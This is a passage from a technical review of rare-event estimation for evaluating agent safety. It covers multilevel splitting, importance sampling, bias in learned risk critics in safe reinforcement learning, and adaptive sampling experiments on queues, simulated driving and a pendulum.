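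More stages also mean more simulation. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, show that the adaptive algorithm makes about N ln(1/p) replacements, each of which requires simulating the rest of a run. With N = 10,000, the ideal figures are:

| Catastrophe probability | Replacements | Relative error of splitting | Relative error of counting with as many runs |
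|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69,000 | 2.6% | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 115,000 | 3.4% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 230,000 | 4.8% | 20,400% |

When the event becomes 100,000 times rarer, the work doubles and the error increases by less than half. The gain at 1 in 1,000 is modest by comparison, and a simple count may be better there because less can go wrong.

The score on the ladder is discrete, so the levels can't be closer together than the rungs. With 10,000 runs per stage, the relative error is 6.7%, about twice the ideal.

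### The best level function

The ideal figures also require the level function to be the catastrophe probability u itself. Cérou and colleagues prove this for random processes that move continuously. As N grows, N times the relative variance approaches ln(1/p) plus a term that depends on how much u varies among the states in which runs first reach a given level. This term is zero if those states all have the same u, because it then makes no difference which of them the algorithm copies. If a few are very dangerous and the rest are nearly safe, the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include the dangerous ones.

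At worst, splitting's variance is twice that of counting with N runs, even though splitting simulates more than N. For a risk of 1 in 100,000 and N = 10,000, the relative error can range from 3.4% to about 450%. Cérou and colleagues point out that the variance of importance sampling, by contrast, can be infinite.

Like the zero-variance proposal, the ideal choice requires already knowing the answer. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) calls it infeasible in practice, because u is usually unknown. But adaptive splitting uses scores only to rank runs, so any function that puts states in the same order as u works equally well. On the ladder, for example, the state's number works as well as the exact probability. Importance sampling needs more information, because the zero-variance proposal depends on the correct ratios between values.

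The direct jump shows what happens when the level function leaves out a route. If the levels are rungs, a first stage of 20,000 trials contains 0.2 jumps on average. There is an 82% chance that it contains none, in which case the estimate is about 0.00001, half the true probability, with an apparent relative error of 4.7%. With one jump, the estimate is about 0.00006, three times the true probability. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but its true relative error is more than 100%.

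If the jump happens in a single step, no level function can help, because there is nothing between state 0 and catastrophe to score. But the jump may only look like a single step. Suppose a gust that overturns a robot builds up in five stages. The gust has a probability of 0.1 of entering each successive stage, and otherwise dies away harmlessly. A level function that counts only rungs scores the first four stages as zero. Of 20,000 first-stage trials, about 2,000 enter the first stage of the gust, 200 the second, 20 the third and 2 the fourth, with 0.2 catastrophes expected. These near misses are in the data, but the algorithm discards them. If the level function scored the stages of the gust like rungs, 4,000 trials would pass the first level, half through the gust and half through the rungs. The final estimate would be 0.00002, with a relative error of about 4.5%.

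Bréhier and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which a simulated particle can move from one valley to another through an upper or a lower channel. At the lowest temperature for which they compared the channels in detail, the crossing probability was about 6 in 100 billion, and roughly three-quarters of that came from the upper channel. They ran adaptive splitting 6 million times, with 100 copies of the particle in each run.

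When the level function was the distance from the starting valley, about half of the successful repetitions used only the upper channel and about half used only the lower. When the level function was the particle's horizontal position, only about 1 in 2,500 successful repetitions used only the upper channel, but their estimates were almost 8,000 times as large as those from the lower channel. The 1,000 largest of the 6 million estimates accounted for more than three-quarters of the average. An evaluator with a few hundred repetitions would probably have seen only the lower channel and reported a stable estimate less than a third of the true value. Researchers call this "apparent bias" because nearly every sample of ordinary size gives too low a result, even though the method is unbiased.

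The frequency of zero estimates and the number of successful copies are both unreliable signs of quality here. The better level function gave an estimate of zero in 38% of repetitions, compared with 8% for the worse one. In one illustration, all 20 copies descended from two of the original runs, so they provided much less evidence than 20 independent crossings would have.

Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with different level functions. Every level function gives the right answer on average, so confidence intervals that don't overlap show that at least one sample is too small. This check takes much less computation than a full count. But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because estimates with different level functions can all miss the same route to the rare event.

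### What each method requires

The cross-entropy method needs a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, and the evaluator must be able to calculate the weight of every run. Both requirements become harder to meet as the number of random inputs grows, because failures can occupy several separate regions that a simple family can't represent, and the weights become numerically unstable. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give these difficulties as a reason for using splitting in their tests of a driver-assistance system.

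Splitting needs no family of proposals and no importance weights. If the simulator can save a state and continue from it with fresh randomness, the evaluator doesn't need to know the probabilities inside it. This is a considerable advantage over importance sampling when the simulator is a large program with its own random number generator. But restarts are useless if all the randomness comes at the beginning, for example in the positions of the other cars, because every copy of a run would then continue in the same way.

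In that case, the evaluator can make small changes to complete runs. Norden and colleagues treat all the random inputs to a simulation as one point. Their program copies the points with the most dangerous results, changes the copies slightly at random and reruns the simulation. It must accept or reject each change by a rule that preserves the true distribution of inputs among those that score above the current level, which usually requires knowing how probable the new point is relative to the old one. The simulator only has to return a single score.

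The ideal variance of ln(1/p)/N assumes that the copies become independent, but the small changes leave some dependence between them. If the changes are too small, the copies remain almost identical, and if they are too large, most copies fall below the current level and the rule rejects them. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the failures their method can find depend on the number of samples and on how well these changes explore the space.

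The cross-entropy method produces a proposal that can generate as many new failures as the evaluator wants. Splitting produces a set of failing runs and an estimate, so Norden and colleagues fit a separate model to those runs to generate more failures.

### When the only signal is failure

Both methods require a score that distinguishes near misses from uneventful runs. Suppose the ladder's simulator reports only whether a run ended in catastrophe. In a first pass of 10,000 runs, all the runs will have the same score with 90% probability. The top 1% is then a random selection of safe runs, and refitting to them reproduces the old proposal, apart from noise. Splitting has no level between the start and catastrophe, so the product has a single factor, the fraction of runs that failed. This is the Monte Carlo estimate, with a relative error of 316%.

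*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to obtain a graded score. For collisions, the usual score is the miss distance, which is how close the two vehicles came. For more complicated requirements, engineers can write the safety rule in a formal language and calculate its "robustness", which is large when a run satisfies the rule easily, small when the run comes close to breaking the rule, and negative when the run breaks it. They can also train a classifier on the failures of earlier versions of the system, which fail more often but in related ways.

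A graded score lets both methods progress in stages, but it may favour the wrong runs. A car that passes a row of parked vehicles at half a metre has a small miss distance but may be in very little danger. Another car, approaching a blind junction too fast, may be in danger even with nothing within 30 metres. Splitting by miss distance would copy the first run and discard the second. Robustness has a similar weakness. Corso and colleagues note that the variables with the largest numerical values can dominate it. Changing a distance from metres to centimetres could then change which runs count as near misses.

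## Errors of risk critics in safe reinforcement learning

Splitting works best when its level function ranks states by their true catastrophe probability, and the ideal importance-sampling proposal depends on the ratios between those probabilities. An agent with too many states to list has to estimate these quantities with a risk critic, a learned function (usually a neural network) that predicts future cost or the chance of failure. Safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn reward within safety limits, uses risk critics throughout training, so its researchers have had good reason to check the critics' accuracy.

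### Cost critics compared with 1,000 episodes

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. It incurs a cost when it does something unsafe, and a cost critic predicts the discounted total of future costs. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined the critics of two standard algorithms. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps meant to keep the predicted cost under the limit. The PID Lagrangian method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight as the agent's cost moves above or below the limit.

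Gao and colleagues used navigation tasks, in which a simple robot or car had to avoid hazards or stay inside a boundary, and running tasks, in which simulated robots had to stay within a speed limit. For various states, they compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both algorithms' critics consistently underestimated this cost during training. They plot the gap for each environment and call it significant but give no figures for its size, so only the direction of the error is firmly established.

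A correction called MICE keeps a memory of states in which the agent incurred a cost. When the agent enters a new state, MICE finds the ten most similar states in memory and adds a cost that grows with the similarity. A balancing factor raises this added cost if the critic's estimate is below the cost observed in recent runs and lowers it if the estimate is above. The factor fades as training goes on. With MICE, the gap between estimated and observed cost shrank towards zero, and the agents broke the cost limit much less often while earning about the same reward. In the running tasks, average cost stayed under the limit throughout training.

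Simpler corrections worked less well. Training two critics and using the larger estimate narrowed the gap but did not close it. Adding a fixed cost of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the reward, and the agents broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. The effect of a correction therefore depends on where it adds cost as well as how much it adds.

### How minimising lowers an estimate

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to minimisation bias. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, each with a true failure probability of 0.1, and its two estimates are independent, each equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. Each estimate is correct on average, but the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, which is 0.05 three times out of four. The estimate for the chosen action therefore averages 0.075, which is 25% too low.

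The bias compounds when each estimate depends on the next. If the agent faces such a choice on every rung of the ladder, with independent errors in the step-up probabilities, the average estimate at the bottom is 0.075⁵, or about 0.24 in 100,000, roughly a quarter of the true risk. The error arises because the agent uses the same noisy estimates to choose an action and to score it. If it scored its choice with an independent set of estimates, the average for each step would be 0.1 again.

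This example fits methods that take an explicit minimum over actions. CPO and the PID Lagrangian method do so only indirectly, by moving the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost. For that case, Gao and colleagues adapt an argument about overestimated rewards. The argument requires small policy steps and a critic whose estimates aren't already too high. Their measurements agree with it but don't rule out other causes. A critic's estimates would also be too low if they lagged behind a policy whose cost was rising, or if they started low. Their appendix notes that a random starting value is likely to be too low in a high-cost region. The partial success of the two-critic method doesn't show which cause is responsible, because taking the larger of two estimates raises the result whatever the cause.

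### Failures that the data do not contain

A critic can also underestimate a danger because its data contain no examples of it. In 10,000 episodes on the ladder, there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe. If none occurs, every training outcome is safe, and a critic that fits the data will predict zero. The remedies for minimisation bias do little here, because the error does not come from choosing between noisy estimates. If two critics both fit the data, the larger of their predictions is still zero. MICE would have no unsafe states to store, and its balancing factor would treat any positive estimate as too high, because the observed cost is zero.

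The benchmarks test frequent dangers rather than rare catastrophes. The cost limit in the main experiments was 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, an agent at the limit is unsafe 2.5% of the time, and 1,000 full-length episodes contain about 25,000 unsafe steps. On the ladder, 1,000 episodes have a 99% chance of containing no catastrophe, so the same check would usually estimate the true value as zero, and a critic that always predicted zero would pass. Expected cost also doesn't determine how likely an episode is to be unsafe, since an average of 25 could mean 25 unsafe steps in every episode or 1,000 in one episode out of 40. The study therefore shows that critics can underestimate even dangers the agent meets often, but not how large the error would be for a rare catastrophe.

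*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives a small counterexample that isolates the missing-data problem. The paper's agents learn mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator that also predicts cost. In the counterexample, an agent chooses once between a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0 and an unsafe action with reward 1 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0. The model's data never included the unsafe event, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions.

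The training method multiplies the predicted cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The predicted cost of the unsafe action is zero, so that action scores 1 whatever the weight. The safe action scores 0, so the agent chooses the unsafe one. The agent then incurs a cost of 1 in the real system, and the method raises the weight. Because the prediction remains zero, the weight rises forever and the agent never changes its behaviour. Feedback from real episodes shows that a violation occurred, but the agent does not learn from it which action to avoid.

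In the counterexample, the agent takes the unsafe action every time and the cost is certain, so a model that kept learning would soon have the missing data. If the action led to catastrophe only once in 100,000 attempts, the model could go a very long time without an example. The real episodes would also show no cost during that time, so the penalty on cost wouldn't rise. The counterexample therefore overstates the warning signal for rare catastrophes.

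Shmueli and Shperberg also compared predicted with real cost over windows of 14 steps. Their world model underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 training runs. In StarCraft battles between teams of eight, where the cost counts lost units, it predicted 0.73 per window, compared with a real cost of 1.08. For a running robot with a speed limit, its predictions were 35% too low on average, ranging from 4% to 68% across three runs. In the battles, its predictions of immediate cost were almost exactly right on average, but its predictions of where the team would go next erred in the same direction as the gap between predicted and real cost.

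The relative error was largest where the real cost was smallest. In one set of runs with the robot, the real cost averaged 0.009 per window, but the model predicted −0.011, even though the cost cannot be negative. Even these events are common compared with catastrophes. For the sparser casualty cost, Shmueli and Shperberg say that the model's recall, the share of costly events it predicts, still has to be measured.

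### Why a low training error is little comfort

An evaluator might judge a critic by its average squared error in predicting how ladder episodes end. A critic that gives every episode the correct probability has an expected error of 0.0000099999, and one that always predicts zero has an expected error of 0.00001. The difference is one part in 100,000, which is far too small to notice and provides a very weak training signal for learning the correct probability.

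Checking a critic against its own later estimates, as TD does, can be even less informative. A critic that always predicts zero has no TD error until a transition enters a catastrophe. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports a similar failure in training assessed on competition mathematics, where the outcome was common. The critic came to explain almost all the variation in its bootstrapped targets, which contain its own later estimates, but this did not mean it predicted real outcomes accurately. Training it on final outcomes instead made learning more stable. Training on final outcomes also removes the circularity when the outcome is a rare catastrophe, but nearly all of those outcomes are zero.

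### Forgetting a catastrophe

A critic that has learned about a danger may later forget it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described this problem in deep Q-networks. These networks estimate the value of each action and train on a replay buffer, which often stores only the agent's most recent experience.

As the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, new safe runs push the old disastrous ones out of the replay buffer. The network keeps adjusting the parameters that all its estimates share, so its estimates for the dangerous states can drift with no data to correct them, and eventually the agent returns to those states. On a purpose-built toy problem and a standard pole-balancing task, the agents kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they trained. A larger penalty for catastrophe doesn't help,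 because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the run. A table of values would not have this problem, since updating one state's value leaves the others unchanged.

Keeping all past experience isn't enough either, because dangerous states become a vanishingly small share of it. A buffer of 10,000 transitions holds about 9,000 ladder episodes and, at any given time, has only about a 9% chance of containing a catastrophe, a chance that falls as the agent improves.

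Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, with its own permanent stores of dangerous and safe states. A state counts as dangerous if a catastrophe followed within a chosen number of steps. Each training batch is drawn equally from the two stores, and the agent's value estimates are lowered in proportion to the model's output. On the toy problems, these agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they scored higher and lost fewer lives. If the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε and the maximum penalty is λ, the penalty reduces the achievable average reward by at most λε.

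Training on batches that are half dangerous states and half safe ones gives the fear model enough dangerous examples, but it distorts the probability of danger. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the states an agent visits is dangerous, and one recognisable kind of state is dangerous 1 time in 1,000. Balanced training multiplies the odds by about 100,000, so a perfectly trained fear model would give that kind of state a danger score of 99% and a state of average risk a score of 50%. An evaluator who knows the overall share of dangerous states can correct the scores, but that share is itself the probability of a rare event.

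### Deliberate overestimates

By 2020, some researchers were designing critics to overestimate risk. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to predict the probability of failure using only a signal that a failure had happened. The agent proposed actions from its policy and rejected those with a predicted risk above a threshold. If it rejected every proposal, it took the one with the lowest predicted risk.

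The overestimate comes from two extra terms in the training loss. One pushes up the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose, and the other pushes down the estimates for actions in the stored data. For a one-step problem in a table, minimising this loss gives

estimate = observed failure rate + α × (π/β − 1),

where π is the probability that the policy takes the action, β is the action's share of the stored data, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.01, an action that the policy takes half the time but that makes up a tenth of the data gets an extra 0.04. An action with those two figures swapped loses 0.008. The average over the policy's own choices is never too low relative to the data, though individual estimates can be.

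If the data come from the policy being judged, π equals β and the correction disappears. A conservative critic therefore guards against actions unfamiliar in the data, but it doesn't change the estimate from an agent's own on-policy log. That estimate is still zero if the log contains no failures.

In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The main comparison allowed a failure probability of 3% per episode, which is 3,000 times the ladder's risk. Quite a few failures occurred even with a threshold of zero, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

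They also prove an upper limit on the failure probability after each policy update, as Gao and colleagues do for expected cost. Both limits include the term √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, δ limits the size of the policy change, and ε is the largest average change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause at any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the values in Gao and colleagues' experiments, this term is about 1,400 times ε. Keeping it below 1 in 100,000 would require ε to be under about 7 in a billion. Such a limit can help in designing an algorithm, but it can't be used to certify that the probability of catastrophe is small.

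Data from other policies can make a critic too pessimistic, even without any deliberate bias. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) pre-trained a critic in a setting where failures were tolerable. They noted that data from an early, reckless policy can make a cautious action look dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They instead trained the critic on runs in which it had screened the actions.

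More recent methods often measure uncertainty by training several critics. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) adds a multiple of the critics' standard deviation to their average prediction, and *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four critics towards the larger of two randomly chosen predictions. This is sensible where the critics' predictions differ, as they may in unfamiliar states. It offers much less protection against a catastrophe that begins in a familiar state, such as one caused by a sudden gust on an ordinary day, because all the critics have been trained on that state thousands of times and predict that it is safe.

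### What overestimation costs

The usual defence of high estimates is that a false alarm loses a little reward, whereas a missed danger may destroy the robot. *Don't Trade Off Safety* adds a good reason to treat cost differently from reward. A reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, but a cost critic's estimates must also have the right magnitude, because the agent compares them with a limit. When an agent must act and can't gather more data, overestimating the risk is often better than underestimating it.

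Excessive caution can hurt performance. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agents learned their tasks more slowly under stricter thresholds. *Safety Modulation* (2025) treats overestimated risk as a fault and adds a regularisation term to prevent it. In Shmueli and Shperberg's battles, agents penalised very heavily for cost avoided combat and won no battles. This did not keep their cost down, because the rules also added cost for surviving units when enemies remained. Caution can also make an overestimate permanent through the hot stove effect.

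Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar trade-off when agents had to reach a target without entering an unsafe region. For a simulated one-legged robot with noisy actions, raising the required probability of success to 0.8 or more sharply increased the cost of movement but barely improved the success rate. Their critic was already pessimistic because discounting lowers the estimated probability of distant successes. They corrected this by dividing the estimate by the average discount on successful runs. On a small grid game, the corrected estimate was much closer to the true probability, but it was no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

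Discounting instead makes a critic that predicts failure, such as the one used by Srinivasan and colleagues, underestimate the probability of failure. The same correction would require the average discount on failing runs, and the agent may not have recorded any such runs.

Overestimation is hardest to justify when the critic is used to measure risk, because the estimate then has to be close to the true value. The conservative critic inflates its estimates by an amount that depends on how far the policy differs from the stored data, so the inflation is harder to remove than a known factor would be. Two equally safe agents can therefore get different estimates because one behaves more like the agents that produced the data.

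## Experiments that use value estimates to steer sampling

A risk critic trained on ordinary runs has little data on dangerous states. In a simulator, its estimates can help collect more, because they indicate where the danger probably lies. Several algorithms estimate the catastrophe probability, use the estimate to choose a proposal distribution, and then use the new samples to improve the estimate. Tests of these algorithms have used problems where an exact calculation or a very large number of ordinary runs gives a reference answer.

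### The loop between estimate and proposal

In its simplest form, the loop repeats three steps:

1. In the current state s, choose a proposal that favours next states with a high estimated risk, following the zero-variance formula but with estimates in place of the true values.
2. Draw the next state s′ from the proposal and calculate the weight of that single step, w = P(s, s′)/q(s′ | s).
3. Update the estimate by û(s) ← û(s) + α [w × target − û(s)], with the same target as in ordinary TD.

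Only the current step needs a weight, because û(s′) stands for the rest of the run. This avoids the long products that make whole-run weights unreliable. As long as the proposal keeps every relevant transition possible, the weighted target averages to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so a bad proposal doesn't change the answer the updates move toward. It only makes the updates noisier or leaves some states with very little data.

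That second effect is the main danger. Suppose a state leads to A or B with equal probability, and each has a true risk of 0.1. If one of the first ten visits to A ends in catastrophe and none of the first ten to B does, which is quite likely, the estimates are 0.1 and 0. The formula then sends every later run to A, so B's estimate stays at 0 and the estimate for the first state settles at 0.05, half its true risk. This loop preserves estimates that are too low, unlike the hot stove effect, which preserves those that are too high.

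The usual protection is a minimum probability for every transition. With a minimum of 1%, 10,000 runs would include about 100 visits to B and about 10 catastrophes there, so the estimate would recover. With a minimum of one in a million, the same 10,000 runs would have only a 1% chance of including any visit to B. For a similar reason, Lorek and colleagues treat finding the failures and fitting the proposal as separate problems, because fitting can't start until there is a meaningful signal to fit.

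### Changing only the rate of the rare event

Frank and colleagues designed a loop for an evaluator who can change only how often the rare event occurs. Their simulator mixes two distributions: it draws the next state from g when the event happens and from f, which describes normal operation, when it doesn't. If ε is the event's probability in the current state, the chance of moving to s′ is

ε g(s′) + (1 − ε) f(s′).

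Normal operation never leads into the set of rare-event states, so the simulator's next state always reveals whether the event has happened.

The algorithm replaces ε with a higher rate ε̂ and leaves f and g unchanged. Both then cancel from the weights, so the evaluator needn't know either of them:

w = ε/ε̂ after a rare event, and w = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after a normal step.

For example, if the event has a probability of 0.001 and the simulator produces it half the time, the weights are 0.002 and 1.998.

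The algorithm also learns what ε̂ should be. For each state it keeps two running averages. R(s) is the part of the state's value that comes from rare events: ε times the average reward plus discounted next value after an event. N(s) is the corresponding part from normal steps, with 1 − ε in place of ε. The new rate is

ε̂(s) = R(s) / [R(s) + N(s)],

with absolute values if rewards can be negative. An event that accounts for a third of a state's value will therefore happen on a third of the simulated steps from it. The rate starts at one half and always stays between δ and 1 − δ, for some small δ, so that neither kind of step disappears from the data. Frank and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the true values in a table, and that a version with linear features converges to the same estimates as ordinary TD.

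When only one rate can be adjusted, the rule does not always choose the best value. Suppose a gust with probability 0.001 always takes a robot to a state with a risk of 0.5, and one in 1,000 ordinary steps also leads to a state with that risk, while the rest are safe. Gusts and ordinary steps contribute equally, so the rule makes half of all steps gusts. This improves the estimate of the gusts' contribution but doubles the weights of ordinary steps, so the total variance of a step barely changes. A gust rate of about 3% would nearly halve the variance.

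The first experiment used randomly generated chains with ten regular states and one rare-event state. Each regular state led to seven others, and to the rare-event state with probability 0.001. Rewards averaged about 1 on ordinary transitions and 10,000 on entering the rare-event state, and the discount factor was 0.7. The ideal rate for sampling the rare event, by a rough calculation, was about one step in four.

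Frank and colleagues gave ordinary TD far more data per step than their own algorithm. Each TD "step" consisted of 2,300 real transitions, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event, while each step of their algorithm was a single transition. TD still had the larger error in its estimate for the starting state, averaged over 70 runs. On these chains, an older algorithm that could change every transition probability did almost exactly as well as theirs, which controlled only the rare event's rate.

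The second experiment was a planning task in which an agent builds and maintains a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Under its policy, the agent first built a tree of nine links, so any link failure cut some cities off from the rest. It then added capacity to a link when its use reached 90%. Undelivered traffic incurred heavy penalties. Each link failed once every 1,460 days on average and stayed down for about 12 hours. The state description had 271 features, and the algorithm learned one rate for the whole network rather than one per state.

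The method settled on a daily probability of 0.155 that some link would fail, so each link failed about once every 54 days. Its value estimate converged quickly, while TD's fluctuated widely and converged slowly. TD reached the same value on longer runs, which is good evidence that the faster estimate was right. But the test used only mildly rare events, since a ten-year episode contains about 22 link failures at the natural rate. The method reduced the computation needed by making demanding simulations less noisy, though Frank and colleagues don't say by how much.

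In both experiments the evaluator gave the algorithm the probability of the rare event, and the algorithm learned the consequences. If the evaluator supplied 0.001 and the true probability were 0.002, the event's estimated contribution would be half what it should be, however long the simulation ran. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem when an agent's chance of entering a dangerous state is unknown. Frank and colleagues say one could learn the probability from data, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

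### Queues with known answers

The older algorithm needs much more information. In *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation* (2006), Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja assume that the evaluator knows every transition probability and can change all of them. An evaluator with that knowledge could solve the Bellman equation directly in a small enough system, so the method is most useful for getting rough answers in systems too large to solve directly. The general idea came from simulations of particle transport, according to *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (2018). Those earlier methods simulated many complete runs before each change to the proposal, while Ahamed and colleagues update both the estimate and the proposal after every transition.

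Ahamed and colleagues mainly tested their loop on two queues in a row, where customers leaving the first join the second. The rare event is that the total number of customers reaches a threshold before the system empties, and its exact probability is available for comparison. They compared the loop with a basic cross-entropy method and with adaptive Monte Carlo, which also builds its proposal from value estimates but weights whole runs. The other two methods started either from the true probabilities or from a hand-chosen proposal that made the queues grow. The loop always started from the true probabilities.

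| Threshold and rivals' start | True probability | Ahamed and colleagues | Adaptive Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, true probabilities | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 seconds | no answer in 2 hours | no answer in 2 hours |
| 12, hand-chosen | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
| 50, hand-chosen | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵² | 36 seconds | 9 seconds | half the truth after 1 hour |
| 150, hand-chosen | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ | 10 minutes | 47 minutes | no answer in 2 hours |

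The estimates agreed with the exact values except where the table shows otherwise. Adaptive Monte Carlo was faster at the two lower thresholds when it had a good starting point, so the new loop's clearest advantage was that it didn't need one.

Two of the failures show the danger of missing important states early on. When adaptive Monte Carlo started from the true probabilities, almost every run in its first pass emptied the system, so the method learned that an empty system has zero risk but little about which other states were dangerous. The next proposal therefore ruled out emptying without pushing the queues towards the threshold, and the first run of the second pass had not finished after two hours and 8.9 billion transitions. The cross-entropy method at a threshold of 50 failed less visibly, giving half the true probability with a very narrow confidence interval after about 800 passes.

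A badly chosen learning rate could also make the new loop give a wrong estimate with a misleading confidence interval. With a threshold of 25, where the true probability is 2.87 × 10⁻²⁵, every learning rate from 0.2 to 0.9 gave the right answer after 300,000 transitions. A rate of 0.1 gave an estimate 45% too high, because the starting values were still affecting it, and a rate of 0.98 that later decreased gave one 26% too low. Both confidence intervals excluded the true probability. At very high rates the estimate is usually too low, with occasional upward jumps when the simulation takes a transition that the proposal had made unlikely. Decreasing the rate later can leave the low estimate in place for a long time.

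The theory gives little guidance here. Ahamed and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the learning rate decreases suitably. For a constant rate, they prove only that the average squared error is eventually at most proportional to the rate. They acknowledge that this bound is of little use when the number being estimated is as small as 10⁻²⁵.

On a network of five queues with 42,505 states, the loop estimated a probability of 7.79 × 10⁻¹⁶ in under two hours, consistent with an earlier, less precise estimate. Neither of the two methods it was compared with converged in ten hours, but the comparison left out improved versions of the cross-entropy method, which had already handled networks with more than a million states. The loop used 2 billion transitions, or about 47,000 per state, which is far too many to run in a detailed driving simulator.

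### Simulated driving and landing

Xu and colleagues adapted this loop to evaluate agents. Their method, accelerated policy evaluation, treats the environment as an adversary that chooses disturbances, such as the actions of another car. The evaluator needs to know and control only the distribution of these disturbances.

In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, the method converged after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for counting. Its episodes were longer, so the reduction in time steps was smaller, about ninefold. Its estimates also varied less between repetitions.

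For larger problems, Xu and colleagues replaced the table of values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between stored examples. They chose this over a neural network partly because neural networks tend not to retain rare examples. They tested this version on two left turns across traffic, each with a different crash probability, and on a simulated moon landing with errors in the controls. The results table gives their results from five repetitions as percentages of the true probability. Its "typical error" is the square root of the average squared error.

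| Test | True probability | Average error of the method | Typical error of the method | Typical error of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, frequent crashes | 6.3% | −1% | 99% | 104% |
| Moon landing | 0.13% | −2% | 98% | 33% |
| Left turn, rare crashes | 1.7 in a million | +64% | 181% | 100% |

On the rare crash, counting had a typical error of exactly 100% because it observed no crashes and always estimated zero. The new method's error was 181%, which is worse than estimating zero without running any episodes. In theory, however, counting over about 1,000 episodes has a relative error of around 2,400%, mostly because one such sample in several hundred contains a crash and greatly overestimates the risk. Counting would need about 180,000 ordinary episodes to reach a relative error of 181%, so the new method saved a great deal of simulation. It found the approximate size of the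 risk but did not measure it precisely. Its estimates were 64% too high on average, but with five repetitions this could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues write that their method had less variance for the landing than counting did, but in their own figures its spread is about three times as large. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the rare crash.

Xu and colleagues also ran a version of the cross-entropy method that divided states and disturbances into small intervals. It produced crashes more often than the new method on both left turns, but its probability estimates were close to zero. They suspect that its proposal had concentrated on a few kinds of crash. A high failure rate in the test is therefore not evidence of a good proposal. To find the rare crash, the new method had to start from a broader distribution of the other car's behaviour, so that some early runs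 would end in collisions.

### Two ways for a pendulum to fall

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the blind spot directly. A controller balanced a pendulum for 20 time steps while random torques disturbed it, and it could fall to the left or right. The evaluator had to know and control the torque distribution, but did not need to restart the simulator from chosen states.

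They compared two neural-network samplers. The value-based sampler follows the loop by learning the chance of failure after each disturbance and moving the proposal towards the zero-variance formula. It assumes that nothing is random once the disturbance is fixed. The policy-gradient sampler extends the cross-entropy method by refitting the proposal to the worst runs while letting it depend on the current state. Both samplers can use several proposals at once. After each batch, they assign each run to the proposal that was most likely to produce it, and each proposal learns only from the runs assigned to it.

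With continuously varying torques the failure probability was 1.96 in 100,000. Each method used 50,000 runs and Corso and colleagues repeated every test ten times. The average sizes of the errors, relative to the true probability, were:

| Method | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| Policy gradient | 51% | 10% | 14% |
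| Value-based | 56% | 30% | 34% |

Counting had an average error of 103%. With one proposal, the policy-gradient sampler's estimate was about 51% too low, and this varied by only 2 percentage points between repetitions. The sampler usually found one way of falling and missed the other, so repeating the test with different random numbers would not have revealed the problem. With two proposals, each specialised in one direction, its estimates were on average 4% too low. Counting would need about 3 million runs for similar precision, roughly 60 times as many as the sampler.

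The sampler that used value estimates did worse than the one that refitted to bad runs. Corso and colleagues suggest that its replay buffer was responsible, since both proposals learned from the same stored data and tried to cover both directions. The policy-gradient sampler also did worse when it used a network's predicted chance of failure as a baseline to reduce noise in its updates, possibly because the network could not represent such small numbers accurately.

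The reference value came from 5 million ordinary runs, which would contain about 98 failures. Its relative error is therefore about 10%, so the experiment can't distinguish a method with a 10% error from a perfect one. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing there were two ways to fall. In early trials, both samplers failed when each step had many separate disturbances.

### Steered simulations of molecules

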